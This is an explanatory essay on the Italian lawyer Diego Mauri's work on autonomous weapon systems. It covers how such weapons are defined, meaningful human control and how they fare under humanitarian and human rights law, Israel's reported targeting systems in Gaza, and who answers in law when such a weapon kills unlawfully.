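# Diego Mauri on autonomous weapon systems under international law

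## Who is Diego Mauri, and what does he count as an autonomous weapon?

Diego Mauri is an Italian international lawyer and associate professor at the University of Palermo who works on autonomous weapon systems (AWS). An AWS is a weapon that, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Mauri asks whether international law allows a machine to decide to use force against a person. Much of the legal debate is about whether such weapons would make mistakes, such as taking a civilian for a soldier. Mauri addresses this question, but he also asks whether a machine may kill even if it complies with every rule on the use of force.

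### Career and writings

Mauri earned his doctorate at Palermo, defending his thesis on 8 March 2019. He held research posts at the University of Florence between December 2018 and October 2022, then returned to Palermo, where he became an associate professor in October 2025, according to his *Curriculum vitae di Diego Mauri*.

Two shorter jobs explain more about his ideas. He was an intern at the Holy See's mission to the United Nations in Geneva in 2015, and returned as its delegate to the international meetings on AWS of April 2016, November 2017 and August 2018, as Mauri (2024) records in an earlier CV. He later wrote a prize-winning article on the Holy See's position, so he writes on that subject as a former participant. In 2017 he spent some months in Berlin as a legal trainee at the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, working on armed drones and Italy. He discusses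 drones throughout his account of AWS, and his model of how an AWS would find its human targets is based largely on them.

The thesis, *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in International Humanitarian Law and Human Rights Law* (Mauri, 2019), has four chapters, which cover the technology, the law of war, human rights law, and human control over weapons, in that order. Mauri's early texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or "LAWS" for short. His book on the same subject, *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Protection of the Human Person* (Mauri, 2022), came out in May 2022. The publisher's summary frames the question as a choice between some form of regulation and a total ban.

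Mauri's book has six chapters: an introduction, a sketch of the debate, AWS under human rights law, AWS under the law of war, the "accountability gap" (the claim that nobody would answer for some of the unlawful harm an AWS causes), and a closing chapter, "Building the bridge to the future". His 2019 thesis covered the law of war before human rights law, and it discussed responsibility within the chapter on human control instead of in a separate chapter. The closing chapter's title seems to echo a US Army colonel's remark, quoted in the thesis, that "we are building the bridge to the future while standing on it".

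The thesis is free to read in full, but Palermo's repository keeps the book's file closed, so readers must buy the book or find a library that has it. Those without access must rely on the thesis for the detail of his reasoning, though it is three years older and he may have changed his mind on some points since. Independent reviews of the book are hard to find. Booksellers print an endorsement by Edoardo Greppi of the University of Torino, who praises Mauri (2022) for presenting human dignity as a compass for those who write rules on AWS. Publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so this one does not show how other specialists received the argument.

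### The law and the Geneva talks

International humanitarian law (IHL) and international human rights law (IHRL) both matter here. IHL, the law of armed conflict, limits the weapons and methods that the parties to a war may use. Its modern treaties begin with the Geneva Convention of 1864, on wounded soldiers, and the best known are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. IHRL protects individuals against states. It governs the use of force in policing, where the right to life is the obvious starting point, and it continues to apply in war alongside IHL. Diplomats discuss AWS mostly as weapons of war. Mauri thinks this is too narrow, because states already use drones to monitor borders and control crowds, and he expects them to use AWS for the same purposes.

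The diplomats meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its member states took up the subject in 2013 and held informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A review conference in 2016 set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, and the CCW High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2025) traces the group's mandate to that decision. Mauri attended the last informal meeting and two sessions of the formal group, including its first.

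Progress has been slow. The experts adopted their latest report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. But Ziegler (2026) reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the 128 member states could not agree in November to start negotiating a binding instrument. The experts will keep drafting until 2028 and will recommend whether the text should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026).

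The dominant phrase in these talks is "meaningful human control" (MHC), the idea that people must have a real rather than nominal role in a weapon's use of force. The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013. Speakers have since used it to mean very different things, and Mauri sorts these meanings by whether a human deliberates on each individual use of force.

Narrow MHC requires a human decision on each use of force against a person. The computer scientist Noel Sharkey, whom Mauri places in this group, wants the operator to understand the situation around the particular attack, be able to notice unexpected changes, have time to think about the target, and be able to call off the attack. Pressing a "fire" button when the machine prompts it would not be enough. Germany, Ireland and the Holy See have supported narrow versions in Geneva.

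Broad MHC requires less than the narrow version. Human beings may exercise it by designing the weapon well and making sure that it behaves predictably. Mauri puts the policy of the US Department of Defense in this group because it requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without mentioning individual attacks. There is a serious argument against the narrow version. People make mistakes too, so involving a person in every decision might lead to more attacks on the wrong target. A government that tells a conference it supports human control could mean either version.

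### Ever further from the target

Mauri opens his account of the technology with the *Iliad*, in which the warrior Idomeneus boasts that he does not fight far away from his enemies. Weapons have since made it possible to fight from increasingly far away. Mauri divides their history by source of power: muscle, from clubs to the crossbow; chemistry, from gunpowder to missiles; the atomic nucleus; computing, under which he places both drones and malicious code; and now artificial intelligence. The recurring aim is to do more harm to the other side while exposing one's own side to less.

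Earlier objections to new weapons are discouraging precedents for anyone who hopes to outlaw AWS on moral grounds. In 1139 a church council forbade the use of crossbows against Christians, partly because a peasant with little training could now shoot down a knight, but the ban did not last. Europeans later called the machine gun immoral, but it was never banned. Attempts to prohibit nuclear weapons have done better, though Mauri grants that they have not fully succeeded.

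He nevertheless distinguishes AWS from drones. A drone pilot sits far from danger but watches the target closely through cameras and decides whether to fire. People have been able to attack from a distance since the bow, but an AWS is new because it, rather than a human, makes the particular decision to attack.

Machines can end up choosing targets even if no general wants them to. Mauri's best illustration is the swarm, a large group of small machines that coordinate by simple shared rules. A single operator cannot steer dozens of them at once, so the operator will choose when to launch the swarm and step in if something malfunctions, while the machines choose individual targets. Mauri does not deny that the operator is still "in control" of the swarm, but he asks what the operator actually decides.

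### Autonomy as a matter of degree

When military engineers call a machine autonomous, they mean only that it performs a task without outside intervention. Mauri does not apply the moral philosopher's sense, in which an autonomous person governs herself by her own law, because machines have no will and form no moral judgments. People still build the machine, program it and decide how much to leave to it, so he calls machine autonomy "a sophisticated camouflage for heteronomy". Heteronomy means rule by somebody else. If people confer the autonomy, the law can limit how much they confer.

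He then compares two ways of defining it. The *static* view draws a line between autonomous weapons and others. In 2011 the International Committee of the Red Cross distinguished an automated weapon, which works by itself in a fixed way, from an autonomous one, which can learn or adapt to changing circumstances. In 2012 Human Rights Watch used three categories: a human *in* the loop must command each attack, a human *on* the loop can override the machine, and a human *out of* the loop does neither. Where the line falls matters a good deal. A British military paper of 2011 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent", a standard so demanding that a weapon could pick out and kill people without meeting it. A House of Lords committee later asked the government to align its definition with those of other states.

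On the *dynamic* view, autonomy is a spectrum, and a single weapon may be at different points on it for different tasks. Mauri takes three measures from other scholars: how often the machine needs its operator, how well it copes with an uncertain environment, and how far it may change its plan to reach its goal. He uses a ten-level scale associated with the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level 4, the machine suggests one course of action. At level 5, it carries out the suggestion if a person approves, and at level 6, it acts unless a person vetoes the action within a limited time. From level 7 upwards, it acts first and reports to a person afterwards, if at all.

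Mauri prefers to treat autonomy as a spectrum. His working definition of autonomy is the reduction of human intervention in a task, down to none at all. Autonomy becomes a legal concern when the task is a "critical function", meaning the selection and engagement of targets, above all human ones. A drone that lands itself is highly autonomous but doesn't raise this concern. For him, the new development is a machine at level 7 or above that selects and attacks a person. He leaves purely digital weapons aside.

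Existing weapons show how the definition works:

- The Israeli Harpy circles over an area and attacks radars whose signals match a stored pattern. Its operator approves a kind of target and does not know in advance which radar it will hit.
- The American Phalanx gun, which defends ships, can fire by itself at incoming missiles. Mauri puts such systems at about level 6 and does not count them as LAWS, because their targets are unmanned munitions.
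- The South Korean sentry turret on the border with North Korea detects human beings but asks an operator for permission to fire, although it apparently has functions that would let it do without.

Mauri's cut-off at level 7 is slightly at odds with his own doubts about level 6, where an operator can still veto the weapon's action. He points out that the operator may have less than a second to do so, and that people tend to trust a computer's answer over their own, which psychologists call automation bias. Such a veto gives the operator hardly any control. The Pentagon's definition avoids this problem by counting a weapon as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. On a spectrum, though, the difference between levels 6 and 7 is small, and Mauri also considers what the human can really do when he discusses meaningful human control (MHC).

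### How a person becomes a target

Mauri calls the process by which an AWS would choose whom to attack "algorithmic target construction", a term he takes from *Defending the Boundary*, a 2017 Geneva Academy briefing by Maya Brehm. His model for it is the "signature strike", in which American drone crews attacked people because of their observed pattern of behaviour, without knowing who they were and sometimes without finding out afterwards.

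In a hypothetical case, an armed group moves weapons along a valley road at night, and an army sends an AWS to patrol above it.

The machine first collects data by filming every vehicle and logging the phones that pass. One pickup truck has made the trip after midnight three times in a week, and each time the driver has unloaded long crates at the same two farms. A real system might also record faces and other bodily measurements, or draw on large databases compiled elsewhere. It has to gather information about everybody on the road because the people of interest can't be identified beforehand.

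Next, algorithms process the data the machine has gathered, comparing the driver's movements with patterns that the program associates with arms couriers. If the program learns from experience, those associations may change as it processes more cases, and its operators may be unable to explain why it ranks one driver above another. Mauri describes algorithms as deterministic, with each step following from the one before, but he does not conclude that the people who use them can predict their results. The program also does not need anything like human intelligence. It can sort drivers by telltale signs, as a spam filter sorts mail, without understanding what the signs mean.

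Finally, the AWS classifies the driver as a "courier" because the match is close enough, and it fires without ever having had his name. He may have been carrying rifles, or he may deliver irrigation pipe at night because the road is empty then.

Mauri calls such a decision "categorical" in two senses. It lacks the spontaneity of a human choice, because the program could only follow its rules. It also treats the man as a member of a class, relying on a pattern of behaviour instead of evidence about what he himself is doing. The second sense is the stronger basis for a legal argument, because the first depends on whether human choices are free in the way it requires, which philosophers have long disputed and a court could hardly settle.

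Even the second sense does not fully separate machines from people. Soldiers at war may attack enemy soldiers because they belong to the enemy's forces, so IHL works partly by category, whereas a police officer must justify force by what the particular person is doing. The Geneva Academy briefing accordingly treats the "scope for categorical killing" under IHL separately from the duty to "individuate" force under IHRL. The model also fits some AWS better than others. A Harpy homing in on a radar does not profile anyone, so the model fits best in places like the valley road, where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians.

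Mauri recognizes that signature strikes put people into categories even though a human still gave the final order. In an AWS, he notes, the algorithm handles the attack as well as the selection. But he finds the selection troubling by itself, because people tend to accept a target that a computer gives them. The same worry applies to decision-support systems, software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Mauri addressed the Israeli army's use of these systems in a 2024 article.

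## Can an autonomous weapon comply with the laws of war and human rights law?

In his 2019 thesis, Mauri tests AWS against the existing rules one at a time and finds that a good enough machine could comply with almost all of them, although he opposes such weapons. He calls the worry about machines' mistakes the "technological objection" and thinks it a poor foundation for a ban, because it holds only until engineers solve the problem. He therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, a machine that performs at least as well as a soldier or a police officer, and asks whether any rule would still forbid it.

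### Is the weapon itself lawful?

IHL has one set of rules on which weapons an army may use and another on how soldiers may use them. To apply the first set, Mauri has to define "the weapon". On a Predator drone, the Hellfire missile does the damage and the aircraft only carries it. He counts the whole system as the weapon, including the software, because in an AWS the software determines when the missile launches.

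Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, bans weapons "of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering". A weapon breaks this rule if the harm it does is out of proportion to the military gain, if it makes death or permanent disability inevitable for whoever it hits, or, on some accounts, if a less injurious weapon would work equally well. Lawyers judge a weapon by its normal use, so an ordinary rifle does not break the rule just because a soldier could use it cruelly, for example by shooting an enemy limb by limb.

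Autonomy has little to do with any of this. If an AWS fired expanding bullets, which states outlawed in 1899, the bullets would make it unlawful. Mauri sees one possible exception, a machine that selects and attacks people but cannot assess the situation at the moment of attack, because such a machine might make death inevitable. This seems to stretch a rule about unsurvivable wounds to cover attacks that nobody stops. He still concludes that AWS as a class do not violate the rule.

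The Protocol also bans indiscriminate weapons, which are those that soldiers cannot aim at a specific military target or whose effects they cannot limit. The German V-1 and V-2 of the Second World War were too inaccurate to hit anything smaller than a city, and nobody can control where a biological weapon spreads. An AWS with good sensors might be more precise than the weapons armies use now. Whether a particular model is precise enough depends on its software and on where an army sends it, so Mauri again concludes that autonomy does not in itself break the rule.

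States must check all this before they field a new weapon. Article 36 of the Protocol obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts one to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state runs its own review, and no international body supervises the results. States must also review a weapon again after they modify it, which could be difficult for software that keeps learning, since it may change after the lawyers approve it. Mauri expects AWS to pass eventually if reviewers look only at technical performance. The International Committee of the Red Cross tells reviewers to consider the Martens Clause too, and Mauri's own case against AWS depends on that clause.

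### A strike on the valley road

The remaining rules of war concern the attack. Suppose the AWS over the valley road has followed the driver to one of the farms, where he has parked his pickup beside a barn and is unloading crates. A family is asleep in the farmhouse, thirty metres away.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell combatants from civilians, and military objectives from civilian objects, and to attack only combatants and military objectives. An attack on the driver may be lawful if he belongs to the armed group or is a civilian taking a direct part in the fighting, but it is unlawful if he is a civilian delivering irrigation pipe. The machine would also have to detect whether he was wounded or trying to surrender, and distinguish a real surrender from a trick.

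The barn is harder to classify. An object becomes a military objective through its nature, location, purpose or use, and only if its destruction offers a definite military advantage at the time. A sensor can recognise a tank, which qualifies by its nature, but a barn qualifies only if the group is using it or means to. Mauri gives the example of the Hirgigo power station in Eritrea, which Ethiopia bombed before it had begun producing electricity. In 2005 an arbitral commission accepted the station as a military objective because the Eritrean army was going to benefit from it, which no camera could have detected by looking at the building.

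Mauri admits that such judgments are difficult for software. But the principle of distinction does not specify who has to make them. If an algorithm can sort people into lawful and unlawful targets more reliably than a frightened soldier, the principle gives no reason to prefer the soldier.

Even if the driver is a lawful target, the principle of proportionality forbids the strike if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The machine might estimate a one in five chance of killing someone in the farmhouse. It would then have to weigh that risk against the value of stopping this courier, which depends on facts outside the valley: the crates may hold a few old rifles, or parts for rockets that the group plans to fire tomorrow. The IHL scholar Marco Sassòli holds that an AWS could not apply the principle unless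 somebody constantly updated it on military plans and operations.

Mauri replies that human commanders have no formula either. Courts ask whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected excessive civilian casualties. He sees no reason why judges could not assess a machine's attack the same way, and he dismisses the complaint that proportionality is too subjective for algorithms as "smoke and mirrors".

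The reply is only partly convincing. Courts can tolerate a vague standard because they can ask the commander for reasons. With an AWS, somebody would have to decide before launch how much risk to a sleeping family is acceptable in attacking a courier, and the machine would apply that value in places its programmers had never seen. Armies already set general limits on civilian harm in advance, but a commander who knows about the farmhouse can depart from them.

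The third principle, precautions in attack, requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to do everything feasible to verify the target. They must also choose means and methods that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive. Here that might mean waiting until the pickup is back on the empty road, or aborting when a child walks out of the house with a torch.

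It is unclear who owes these duties once the machine is in the air. Some lawyers assign them to the commanders who plan the operation. On that reading, only what the commander could have known at launch counts, so the rule does not cover the child with the torch. The British military lawyer William Boothby compares an AWS to a cruise missile, which nobody can recall after firing. The comparison is too favourable to the AWS, because a person chose the cruise missile's destination and nobody chose this farm.

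Mauri reads the duties more broadly. The official commentary on the Protocol records that most delegations also wanted to cover junior officers who make quick decisions in close combat, and he infers that the duties extend to the moment of attack. He would welcome an override switch but doubts that people could use it in time if fighting speeds up. The AWS itself would then have to decide to abort, and he finds it impossible to rule out that engineers will build one that can. This step has the least support in the text, because "those who plan or decide" most naturally means people, and he concedes that most of the article seems to be written for them.

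His difficulty arises because the law has separate rules for weapons, which are tools, and combatants, who make choices, and an AWS resembles both. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta regards advanced systems as "robo-combatants" that fall outside weapons reviews. Rebecca Crootof, another legal scholar, thinks both comparisons are misleading and that states need a new treaty. Mauri agrees with her that AWS are something new, but he does not accept that this makes existing IHL useless for regulating them.

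### When the police use force

International humanitarian law does not apply outside armed conflict, and human rights law sets a stricter standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main global treaty on the subject, forbids states from arbitrarily depriving anyone of life. Mauri divides the test for police killings into legality, necessity and proportionality.

Legality requires the law to set out, in enough detail, when officers may use lethal force and with which weapons. A parliament could pass such a law for AWS, so this is the easiest requirement to meet.

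Necessity is much more demanding. Officers may kill only when they cannot otherwise protect life, and must first try persuasion, then less dangerous weapons, where circumstances allow. Mauri imagines an armed suspect who has barricaded himself in a compound and is shooting at passers-by. An AWS would have to order him to surrender, recognise whether he was doing so, and shoot only if he remained a threat. Unlike an officer, it could let him fire at it without putting a life at risk. In a similar case in Dallas in 2016, police used a bomb-disposal robot to kill a gunman in a parking garage. People made the decision to kill, so the robot was not an AWS. The international lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell argued that the police had no immediate need to kill the gunman.

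Proportionality here means something different than in war: the force must be weighed against the seriousness of the offence and the purpose of using it. For example, police may not shoot a fleeing suspect who threatens nobody, even if he will otherwise escape. When the European Court of Human Rights judges police use of force, it asks whether the officer honestly believed, for good reasons, that the force was necessary. It applied this test in 2016 to the death of a Brazilian man whom London police had mistaken for a suicide bomber.

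A machine has no honest beliefs, so Mauri adapts the test. An investigator would use the machine's records to establish what it had detected and how it had responded, then compare its response with what a human officer would have done. If the officer would have acted in the same way, the killing would meet the standard. But the Court forgives honest mistakes partly because a stricter rule might endanger the lives of officers and others. An AWS has no life to lose, so the case for giving it the same allowance is weaker when it protects only itself. Mauri notes that a machine cannot act in self-defence, but he does not change the allowance.

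States also have duties before and after they use force. They must plan operations to minimise the risk to life, including through their choice of weapon. The European Court found against Russia for dropping heavy bombs on a Chechen village, but did not find its use of an incapacitating gas in the Moscow theatre siege disproportionate, because the gas left the hostages a good chance of surviving. An AWS could carry less lethal weapons, and Mauri thinks it could satisfy this duty if it aimed them as carefully as a person would.

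Mauri has more difficulty with the duty to train officers. The European Court expects training to instil respect for human life as a fundamental value, and he accepts that no algorithm understands what a life is worth. He answers that the training exists to prevent excessive force, so a machine programmed to prevent excessive force fulfils the purpose of the training without that understanding. He is right if the Court wants officers to respect life only so that they shoot less, but not if it thinks people are owed that respect even when an officer has good grounds to shoot, because a machine that avoids excessive force still does not provide it.

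After a death, the state must investigate effectively. An AWS might help, because it could record everything it detected and did. It could also make an investigation impossible if nobody can explain why its software made it fire. Mauri therefore requires that investigators be able to reconstruct the decision and that the state be able to assign responsibility for it.

### Is killing by machine arbitrary in itself?

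Mauri then looks for something in human rights law that would rule out AWS however well they performed. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had set out such an argument, that if lethal decisions belong to human beings, every death that results from a machine's decision is arbitrary. The breadth of the term "arbitrary" leaves some room for this argument. The drafters of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights disagreed over whether it meant only illegal or also unjust, and the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the Covenant, now reads it to include inappropriateness, injustice, unpredictability and unreasonableness.

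Mauri does not think this is enough to make a ban part of existing law. Judges and committees have called killings "arbitrary" when they were unnecessary, discriminatory or without due process, and have not treated the identity of the killer as a separate ground. He likewise rejects the related argument that force from a machine is "inhuman" treatment by definition, because "inhuman" describes what the victim suffers and not who inflicts it. He does take from the ban on arbitrary killing a requirement that people be able to explain and understand each decision to use lethal force, which could exclude some self-learning systems.

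His other candidate is the right, found in European data protection instruments, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. Applied to lethal force, this right would seem to prohibit AWS outright. But it has exceptions where a law authorises the decision and provides safeguards, and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does not cover criminal law enforcement. Mauri keeps only a weaker idea, which some scholars call a right to "legibility". Under it, people should be able to find out beforehand how the algorithms work, and afterwards why they produced a particular result.

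Overall, Mauri finds that these bodies of law regulate how people use force, but that the rules he tests do not require a human being to make the decision. An AWS that met every requirement would be lawful under those rules. He turns to humanity and human dignity for a stronger objection.

### How much depends on the engineering

Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, is far more pessimistic. It identifies conflicts with six obligations and principles: the right to life, peaceful assembly, human dignity, non-discrimination, privacy and the right to a remedy. Human Rights Watch co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign and advocates a treaty, but its arguments still deserve an answer.

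On the right to life, Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could ever read people as well as humans do. Police officers judge a threat partly from tone of voice and facial expression. They can relate to a suspect as a fellow human being and calm them by talking, and most people have an inhibition against killing that software lacks. A suspect facing a robot might behave strangely out of fear, and the robot might misclassify this as aggression.

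Mauri could accept all these points about today's machines and keep his conclusion, because he asks what would follow if engineers overcame the machines' limitations. The disagreement is largely about forecasts, some of which are riskier than others. Software now converses fluently, so a machine that negotiates no longer sounds far-fetched, even if a cornered gunman might not trust it. Mauri, however, offers little evidence that machines will reach the standard he assumes. His argument shows that the technological objection could stop applying, but he sometimes writes as though it certainly will.

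Mauri and Human Rights Watch also treat privacy differently. Mauri infers from European surveillance cases that a state would need an especially strong justification for an AWS's blanket data collection, because it would be collecting the data in order to kill. Human Rights Watch holds that mass surveillance can never be necessary and proportionate, which would rule out such collection entirely.

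Both sides can cite the Human Rights Committee. In its comment on the right to life, it advised states not to develop and operate AWS unless they can establish that using them conforms with that right. This is close to Mauri's conditional view, although it puts the burden of proof on the state. In 2020 the Committee went further on protests, where a peaceful crowd may include a few violent people and where masks or mock weapons may be part of the message. Human Rights Watch reports its statement that fully autonomous systems capable of lethal force "must never be used for law enforcement during an assembly". The Committee's comments carry authority but do not bind states as a treaty does. Mauri's thesis came out a year before this statement and does not examine the right of assembly separately. Still, his finding that human rights law nowhere requires a human decision now needs at least a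 qualification for protests.

### Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy

Mauri applied the rules to three decision-support systems that Israel was already using in the war in Gaza. Gospel helps to build target profiles of fixed objects such as buildings, and Lavender does the same for people, according to Sylvia (2025). Democracy Now! reported that Lavender listed up to 37,000 Palestinians, citing an investigation by the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call. The third system, Where's Daddy, reportedly tracked listed people so that the army could strike them at home at night, when they were with their families.

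That investigation, published in April 2024, also produced two figures that dominate the legal discussion. One unnamed source reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just long enough to check that the person was male (Longreads, 2024). The publications also put Lavender's error rate at about 10% (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

The Israeli military disputes this account. It denied using an AI system "that identifies terrorist operatives" in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), and said its analysts independently verify each target's legality. It also called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people soldiers may attack (Opinio Juris, *Expedient or Reckless?*, 2024). RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully check either version without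 access to the systems.

Mauri (2024), in *Numeri, persone, umanità*, relies on the investigation's figures but describes them as allegations. He argues that IHL does not prohibit decision-support systems as such, but that Israel's use of these three systems conflicts with distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack, and with the principle of humanity. He also thinks the systems affect how people interpret and apply the rules, and he hopes judges will rediscover what the rules contain.

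The figures support some parts of this argument better than others. If the error rate and the size of the list were both right, some 3,700 people would have been on it by mistake. That is an appalling number, but IHL sets no maximum error rate, and Mauri's own thesis would require a comparison with how often analysts make mistakes without Lavender. The 20-second checks are more damaging, at least if other officers worked as this one did. The duty of precaution requires doing everything feasible to verify a target, and a quick check that someone is male does not establish that he is a fighter. The army could hardly argue that a longer check was impossible if it was striking people asleep at home.

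## Who answers when an autonomous weapon kills unlawfully?

In the Gaza cases an officer approved each strike, so a court would know whom to question. With an AWS there may be no such person, and critics call this the accountability gap. Heyns argued to the UN in 2013 that so many people share in deploying an AWS that responsibility may fall on none of them, and that civilians would be less safe without the threat of punishment. He concluded that using a weapon is unethical and unlawful if its nature makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible for its effects. The usual remedy is narrow MHC, since a person who decides on each attack can be held responsible for it.

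Mauri accepts in his thesis that autonomous weapons could create gaps in responsibility, but he denies that they must, or that only narrow meaningful human control would close those gaps. In the abstract of his book, Mauri (2022) also asks whether responsibility can be "properly allocated". He quickly dismisses holding the machine responsible, because almost everyone agrees that it has no moral agency. That leaves individuals, companies and states, and the law can hold all three responsible for the same death.

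Suppose the AWS over the valley road misidentifies the man delivering irrigation pipe as an arms courier and kills him and his two passengers. The army had tested the weapon in similar terrain, its lawyers had approved it, and the commander followed the manual. Nobody intended or foresaw the deaths.

### Prosecuting a person

War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. A reckless person accepts that harm may happen without being certain that it will. The statute of the International Criminal Court is stricter and normally requires "intent and knowledge", which covers someone who knows that the result will follow in the ordinary course of events.

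Some AWS killings would meet these tests easily. A programmer might build a weapon to shoot on sight, or a commander might send one into a village knowing it cannot tell fighters from civilians. Prosecutors could charge either even though no human chose the individual victims, so narrow MHC is unnecessary in such cases.

The valley case is much harder. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) argues that nobody can, or should, be criminally liable when a weapon does something like this and no human acted intentionally or recklessly. She thinks such cases are bound to occur because complex systems eventually have accidents, such as Three Mile Island and the Challenger disaster, and in war an enemy is also trying to make the system fail.

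Mauri considers two ways of extending criminal liability. One is to punish negligence, which international criminal law rarely does but national law often does. He criticises Crootof for neglecting this option. Negligence liability would cover an officer who skipped a test. But nobody was careless in the valley, so convicting the commander would punish him without fault.

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, superiors answer for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or had reason to know of them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine fits autonomous weapons poorly because a weapon cannot commit a crime or be punished. Tribunals have also required that the commander had alarming information, and a commander whose weapon has a good record would have none. The legal scholar Peter Margulies would adapt the doctrine by making commanders liable unless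 they review the weapon regularly, keep its decisions intelligible and preserve a way to override it. Thompson Chengeta wants a human to supervise the weapon in real time. Mauri reports that no solution has won general acceptance.

His more important answer is that criminal law *should* leave blameless people alone, so the absence of a defendant in the valley is not a defect. This is convincing for a true accident, but less so when dozens of engineers and officers each make a small mistake, none bad enough to prosecute, and the mistakes together cause a massacre. Mauri cites scholars who describe this problem of many hands, but he responds by looking beyond criminal law.

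### Suing the manufacturer

The driver's family might sue the company that built the weapon. When Mauri wrote the thesis, no binding treaty regulated corporate responsibility for failing to respect IHL or human rights, although UN negotiations had been under way for several years. The family would therefore depend on national courts.

Mauri thinks the company could be liable for negligence if it designed the weapon badly. If the weapon behaved in a way nobody could have foreseen, strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, would suit the case better. Either claim would be hard to win. Courts seldom hold weapons developers liable even for design defects, and are even less likely to do so if the company warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets. Because the deaths happened abroad, the company's home courts may also lack jurisdiction. In some countries, including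 the United States, military contractors have broad immunity.

Opponents of strict liability add that manufacturers would pass the cost on, through higher prices, to the governments that buy the weapons. This is not obviously a bad result, since the government chose to use the weapon, but it suggests that the family might do better to claim against the state directly.

### Holding the state responsible

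Mauri calls state responsibility the least explored of the three and possibly the most promising. States can afford to pay, and having to pay for unlawful killings gives them a reason to buy weapons that comply with the law. Alternatives Humanitaires (2026) restates the basic, undisputed rule that a state is responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including one that involves AI. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, an act is wrongful if it is attributable to the state and breaches one of the state's obligations.

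Attributing the attack to the state is the easier part of establishing its responsibility. Mauri argues that the attack can be attributed to the state even if the commander, a state organ, only launched the weapon and the machine made the unlawful choice. The 2001 articles on state responsibility attribute conduct to states in many cases where someone other than an organ carries it out, and even where an organ exceeds its instructions. A state therefore cannot disown an attack merely because its officer did not expect it.

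Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, goes further by proposing that fully autonomous weapons be treated much like state organs, so that whatever they do counts as the state's conduct. According to the Asser Institute, a research centre in The Hague, she also thinks existing law, properly applied, is more than sufficient for attribution. Mauri largely agrees. But attribution only establishes that the attack was the state's act, and the family must still show that the attack broke a rule.

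The state may also be excused by force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control that makes it materially impossible to comply with an obligation. Mauri examines this plea closely because the literature on AWS had mostly overlooked it.

The army would struggle to call the mistake unforeseen if the manufacturer had warned it that the weapon could behave unpredictably. However, the Commission's commentary excludes only events that were foreseen or easy to foresee, and nobody foresaw this one. The question of control is harder, because lawyers now apply the plea to the particular situation rather than the whole operation, and no human was controlling the weapon in the seconds before the attack. Mauri admits that narrow MHC would matter here, because a state could hardly claim that no human was in control of an attack its own officer had just approved.

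A state loses the excuse if its conduct contributed to the situation or if it assumed the risk. Mauri relies mainly on the contribution rule, because the army helped to cause the mistake by launching the weapon. The commentary is more lenient towards states that contribute unwittingly and in good faith, but he thinks a causal link should suffice. He is less sure about assumed risk, because the commentary requires an unequivocal undertaking to those owed the obligation, and armies do not normally give one to people they might attack.

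Mauri gives three more reasons to expect a plea of force majeure to fail. The commentary does not bind judges, tribunals have rarely accepted the plea, and it cannot excuse the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule from which no state may depart. He counts the right to life, distinction and proportionality among these norms. If a court accepted his list, the last argument would defeat the plea, but it applies only where there was a breach.

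### When nobody was at fault

Mauri (2023), in *Chi uccide paga* ("the killer pays"; English version 2024), finds the more serious difficulty at this earlier step. The 2001 articles make fault a condition of state responsibility only if the rule allegedly broken requires it, and Mauri argues that the rules on targeting do. They oblige armies to take "feasible" and "reasonable" precautions, which is a standard of care. On this reading, an army that meets the standard has broken no rule, even if it hits the wrong person.

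Mauri compares three situations. A state is responsible under existing law if it deliberately sends a weapon designed for places without civilians into a crowded city. It is also responsible if it fails to test the weapon properly or ignores a fault it should have noticed. The valley case belongs to a third group, which he calls "false positives", where the weapon chose the wrong target and nobody could reasonably have prevented it. He accepts that there is a real gap in responsibility for these cases.

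Human error already produces the same gap. The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission treated some mistaken bombings as tragic consequences of war rather than breaches. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, including seven children, and the Pentagon called it an "honest mistake". The United States often pays victims' families in such cases without accepting any legal duty to do so.

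Sometimes the fault lies in the planning. In *McCann* (1995), British soldiers had shot dead suspects in Gibraltar, wrongly believing that they were about to set off a bomb. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest but held the United Kingdom responsible because of failures in the wider operation. The driver's family would have to look for similar failures. Unless investigators could reconstruct the weapon's decision, they could not tell a false positive from a malfunction that the army should have caught.

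Mauri concedes more to the other side in the 2023 article than he did in the thesis. The main threat to state responsibility in the thesis was a plea that he expected to fail, but in the article the family's claim can fail even if the state pleads nothing.

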